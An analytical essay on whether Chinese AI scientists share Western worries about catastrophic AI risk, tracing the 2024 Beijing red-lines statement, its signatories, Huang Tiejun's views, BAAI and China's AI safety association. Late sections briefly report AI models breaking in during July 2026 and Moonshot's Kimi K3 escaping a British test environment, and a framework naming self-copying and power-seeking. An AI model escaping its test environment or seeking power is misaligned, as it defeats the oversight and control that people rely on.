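In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes the remark as an example of a common assumption. The Beijing statement is enough to show that Mahnken was wrong, because 13 people at institutions in mainland China, including Huang, had signed its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" fifteen months earlier. But the signatures are much weaker evidence that most Chinese AI scientists share the worry, or that anyone in China will act on it.

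### How observers read the meeting

The Financial Times inferred tacit endorsement by the state. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) instead quotes Toby Ord, one of the Oxford signatories, on the scientists' own views. He found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, which is useful testimony, but only about those who attended.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety, saw a consensus among leading Chinese and Western scientists that might later help governments agree on red lines. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, highlighted Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance because neither had previously expressed major concerns about the most advanced AI. Readers probably learned more from their signatures than from those of Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who had already signed at Ditchley.

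In October 2024, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* to help the British and American AI safety institutes decide which Chinese bodies to approach. They recommended BAAI only for international cooperation, and pointed to other institutions for testing models and for technical research. They noted that Huang and Zhang Hongjiang had expressed concern about extreme risks, and thought BAAI's main contribution to safety was probably bringing people together.

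Matt Sheehan wrote in the title of his August 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that China's views on AI safety were changing "quickly". Singer, Elmgren and Guest were more cautious in their 2025 Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They described a small, well-connected group with "authentic concern" about advanced AI, whose views were still in the minority in Chinese AI policy. Elmgren and Guest also worked on the think tank's survey, so the paper and the survey are not independent.

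The most hopeful reading is a collection of Chinese statements, mostly by officials, that suggest a willingness to cooperate. MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published it in April 2026. Neither Huang nor the Beijing statement appears in it. A collection of promising signals will naturally leave out discouraging ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". MIRI did not add this when it updated its collection on 13 October.

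### Reasons for doubt

The list of 13 signatories cannot show what share of Chinese AI researchers would agree with the statement, because the signatories were not chosen to be representative. The organisers presumably invited people they expected to be sympathetic, and anyone who disliked the text could decline to sign it.

A survey of those researchers could show their opinion, but none of the readings above relies on one. Elmgren and Guest searched open sources for their first study, and the Carnegie paper of 2025 draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese people said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That figure describes the public, and it doesn't measure fear of a disaster. A researcher could expect great benefits and still fear a disaster,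 as Huang seems to.

Disagreement among Chinese technologists is easy to find. At BAAI's own conference in June 2026, Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, told Huang that people fear every new technology at first and that fire must have been at least as frightening as AI. *智源黄铁军* (Ren, 2026), a report for the Economic Observer, describes the exchange.

Some people who did not sign also appeared concerned. On 16 March 2024, five days after the Beijing meeting, a group of legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan published a draft national AI law. It would require government registration and yearly safety tests for "critical AI systems", including foundation models above an unspecified size. It would exempt free, open-source models altogether, whereas the Ditchley signatories had wanted governments to register those too. The scholars evidently took some of the same risks seriously but gave more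 weight to development.

Political limits on speech make any public statement from China harder to interpret. Chinese experts rarely contradict the party in public, and some may repeat a message they have been told to promote. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that they have considerable freedom when the leadership has not yet settled its view, which was roughly the case in March 2024. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk four months earlier, so the topic was safe to discuss. But the leadership did not make an AI safety supervision system a formal goal until July 2024, so the signatories were probably a little ahead of the official line.

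Some experts may also sign such texts to join what the essay calls a "global class of farsighted technical visionaries". According to the essay, this is more likely when someone's interest in safety is recent and thin. By that test, Huang's signature is fairly credible, because he had been writing about safety for nine years. The signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang, the two that gave observers new information, are less credible.

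The essay argues persuasively against a stronger suspicion, that Chinese warnings exist mainly to reassure foreigners while China races ahead. Most of the warnings it collects are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Huang's 2015 article and the 2021 paper fit this description, but the Beijing statement does not, since its signatories issued it in two languages for an international audience.

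### What the signatories did next

As AI Safety in China pointed out, the statement committed neither Zhipu nor ByteDance to any specific measure. Zhipu went further in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version. These promises are also voluntary, but outsiders can ask to see a framework with thresholds.

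Later in March 2024, just after signing the Beijing statement, Zhang Hongjiang called for at least 10 or 15% of AI research spending to go to safety. The statement had asked for at least a third. For a developer with a research budget of 300 million yuan, the statement would mean spending at least 100 million yuan on safety, while Zhang's proposal would mean at least 30 to 45 million.

This was Zhang's first individual call for a minimum. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, who had signed both statements, had also asked for less than a third. Perhaps they saw the joint figure as an aspiration and their own figures as something Chinese companies might accept. In any case, a signature on the statement is weaker evidence that someone supported every number in it than that they wanted more safety research.

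Zhang was still concerned in September 2026, when he told Cheng that spending on safety research was far from enough and that the July break-in by OpenAI's models made him fear AI had already crossed some of the red lines. It worried him most that nobody had designed the system to do harm. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), an English account of the same interview, quotes him as saying that national interests "must yield" to risks to humanity's survival. He also recalled a Berkeley professor at Ditchley asking how much of the research money for nuclear power stations went to safety. Zhang had used the nuclear comparison in March 2024 to argue for his 10 or 15%, so he seems to have picked up the argument at the dialogues.

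### Huang after the Beijing meeting

Huang's forecasts hardly changed. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do, be able to do anything they can, and work orders of magnitude faster. He wondered what would be left for people to do.

His ideas about how to respond fit the Beijing statement less well. When an interviewer asked him in mid-2025 whether advancing AI's capabilities and making it safe were contradictory aims, he replied that one should not blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness, but build stronger shields. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield.) But three of the Beijing red lines forbid a system even to have certain abilities, however good the defences are. Huang could consistently support a few such bans and want faster progress on everything else, but he did not put it that way.

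In the same interview, he claimed that the 2023 pause letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared. This is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Elsewhere he called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. Equal investment would put half of a budget toward responding to risks, more than the third in the Beijing statement.

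By June 2026 he sounded more resigned. At the BAAI conference, he compared people and AI to parents and children, who quarrel but cannot be separated. He described AI as something of a black box and, according to Ren, said people could not control it or make sure that it only benefited them. He hoped people and AI would find a way to coexist rationally.

Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), based on a press session at the conference, reports that Huang called the self-evolution of AI "feasible but not controllable", while opposing exaggerated talk of danger. His view of self-evolution is close to the reasoning behind the first red line, on systems that copy or improve themselves. The signatories wanted to forbid such systems, while Huang hoped for coexistence.

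He was much more confident about robots. He said their makers would never leave them to act as they pleased, people could monitor and correct every step, and a robot's intentions would be completely transparent. It is hard to see how a black box could have transparent intentions. Perhaps he meant today's robots in one case and a future, more capable AI in the other, but he may not have worked out a single position.

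Huang's own remarks are a better guide to his views than his absence from the Venice and Shanghai lists, which is not evidence that he changed his mind. They suggest that he still expects AI to surpass people and still sees danger in it, but has less faith in limits than the Beijing text expresses. In some ways his views are closer to those in his more hopeful 2015 article.

### BAAI's safety work

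*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises Huang for not matching his words with resources. It finds that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", so Huang's stronger shields do not seem to have become a priority at his own institute. Most of the projects he and reporters discussed in June 2026 were about other things, including general-purpose robots, a model that turns brain signals into text and images, and a simulated heart that surgeons already use in operations.

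The signatures were a poor predictor of which Chinese institute would invest in safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not sign the Shanghai statement, yet his laboratory does some of the most substantial safety research in China. It has published a framework for managing extreme risks that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines".

The criticism is fair, but BAAI deserves more credit for its work as a convenor. It has also collaborated with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first public sign that China might set up its own AI safety institute came from a panel at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, when several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea after comments by Max Tegmark.

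### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Singer and colleagues profile four people who were important in building it, all of whom had signed the Beijing statement: Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng.

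A document from the launch also shares some of the Beijing statement's ideas. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning about AI systems that might threaten human existence. Its Chinese text asks that the international community have the means to curb the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models, almost the same phrase as in the statement's passage on registration. Someone who worked on the document had probably read the statement closely.

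The association is the best evidence that the signatories had influence, but it has little power. As of June 2025, it seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, and it did not test models. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

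Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because China wanted a place in international discussions. That seems right, since a government worried mainly about dangerous models would have wanted somebody to test them. The experts and the officials who supported them may have had different motives, and both got something they wanted.

### Where the scientists and the state differ

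Chinese officials now use much of the scientists' vocabulary. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework to September 2024. The framework's drafters did not rule out that AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Two of those behaviours are on the Beijing Statement's list, published six months earlier, though the drafters could have taken them from many other sources.

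Singer and colleagues had predicted that a major incident could quickly turn official attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. Several incidents followed in the summer of 2026, including one in August in which a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a British test environment. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at China's cyberspace regulator, told reporters that such events required vigilance against "extreme" loss of control. According to Guangming Online's *中央网信办* (2026), this was one of five risks Wang listed, along with the "technological hegemony" of certain countries.

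The incidents did not lead Beijing to slow AI development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who set out six main risks. Chen began with threats to the political system, such as a faked video of a senior leader that might set off unrest. Lee summarises his remedies as stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Meanwhile, the government wants AI agents and similar products to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

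Lee accepts that the scientists' concern is real, though someone at an American organisation concerned with technological competition with China might be expected to play down Chinese caution. Lee argues that the scientists have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The decisions of September 2026 support this argument. Beijing and Washington agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down.

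According to CNA's article of the same title as the Reuters report (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Xi Jinping holds that AI must always remain under human control, but Huang said in June that people could not control it.
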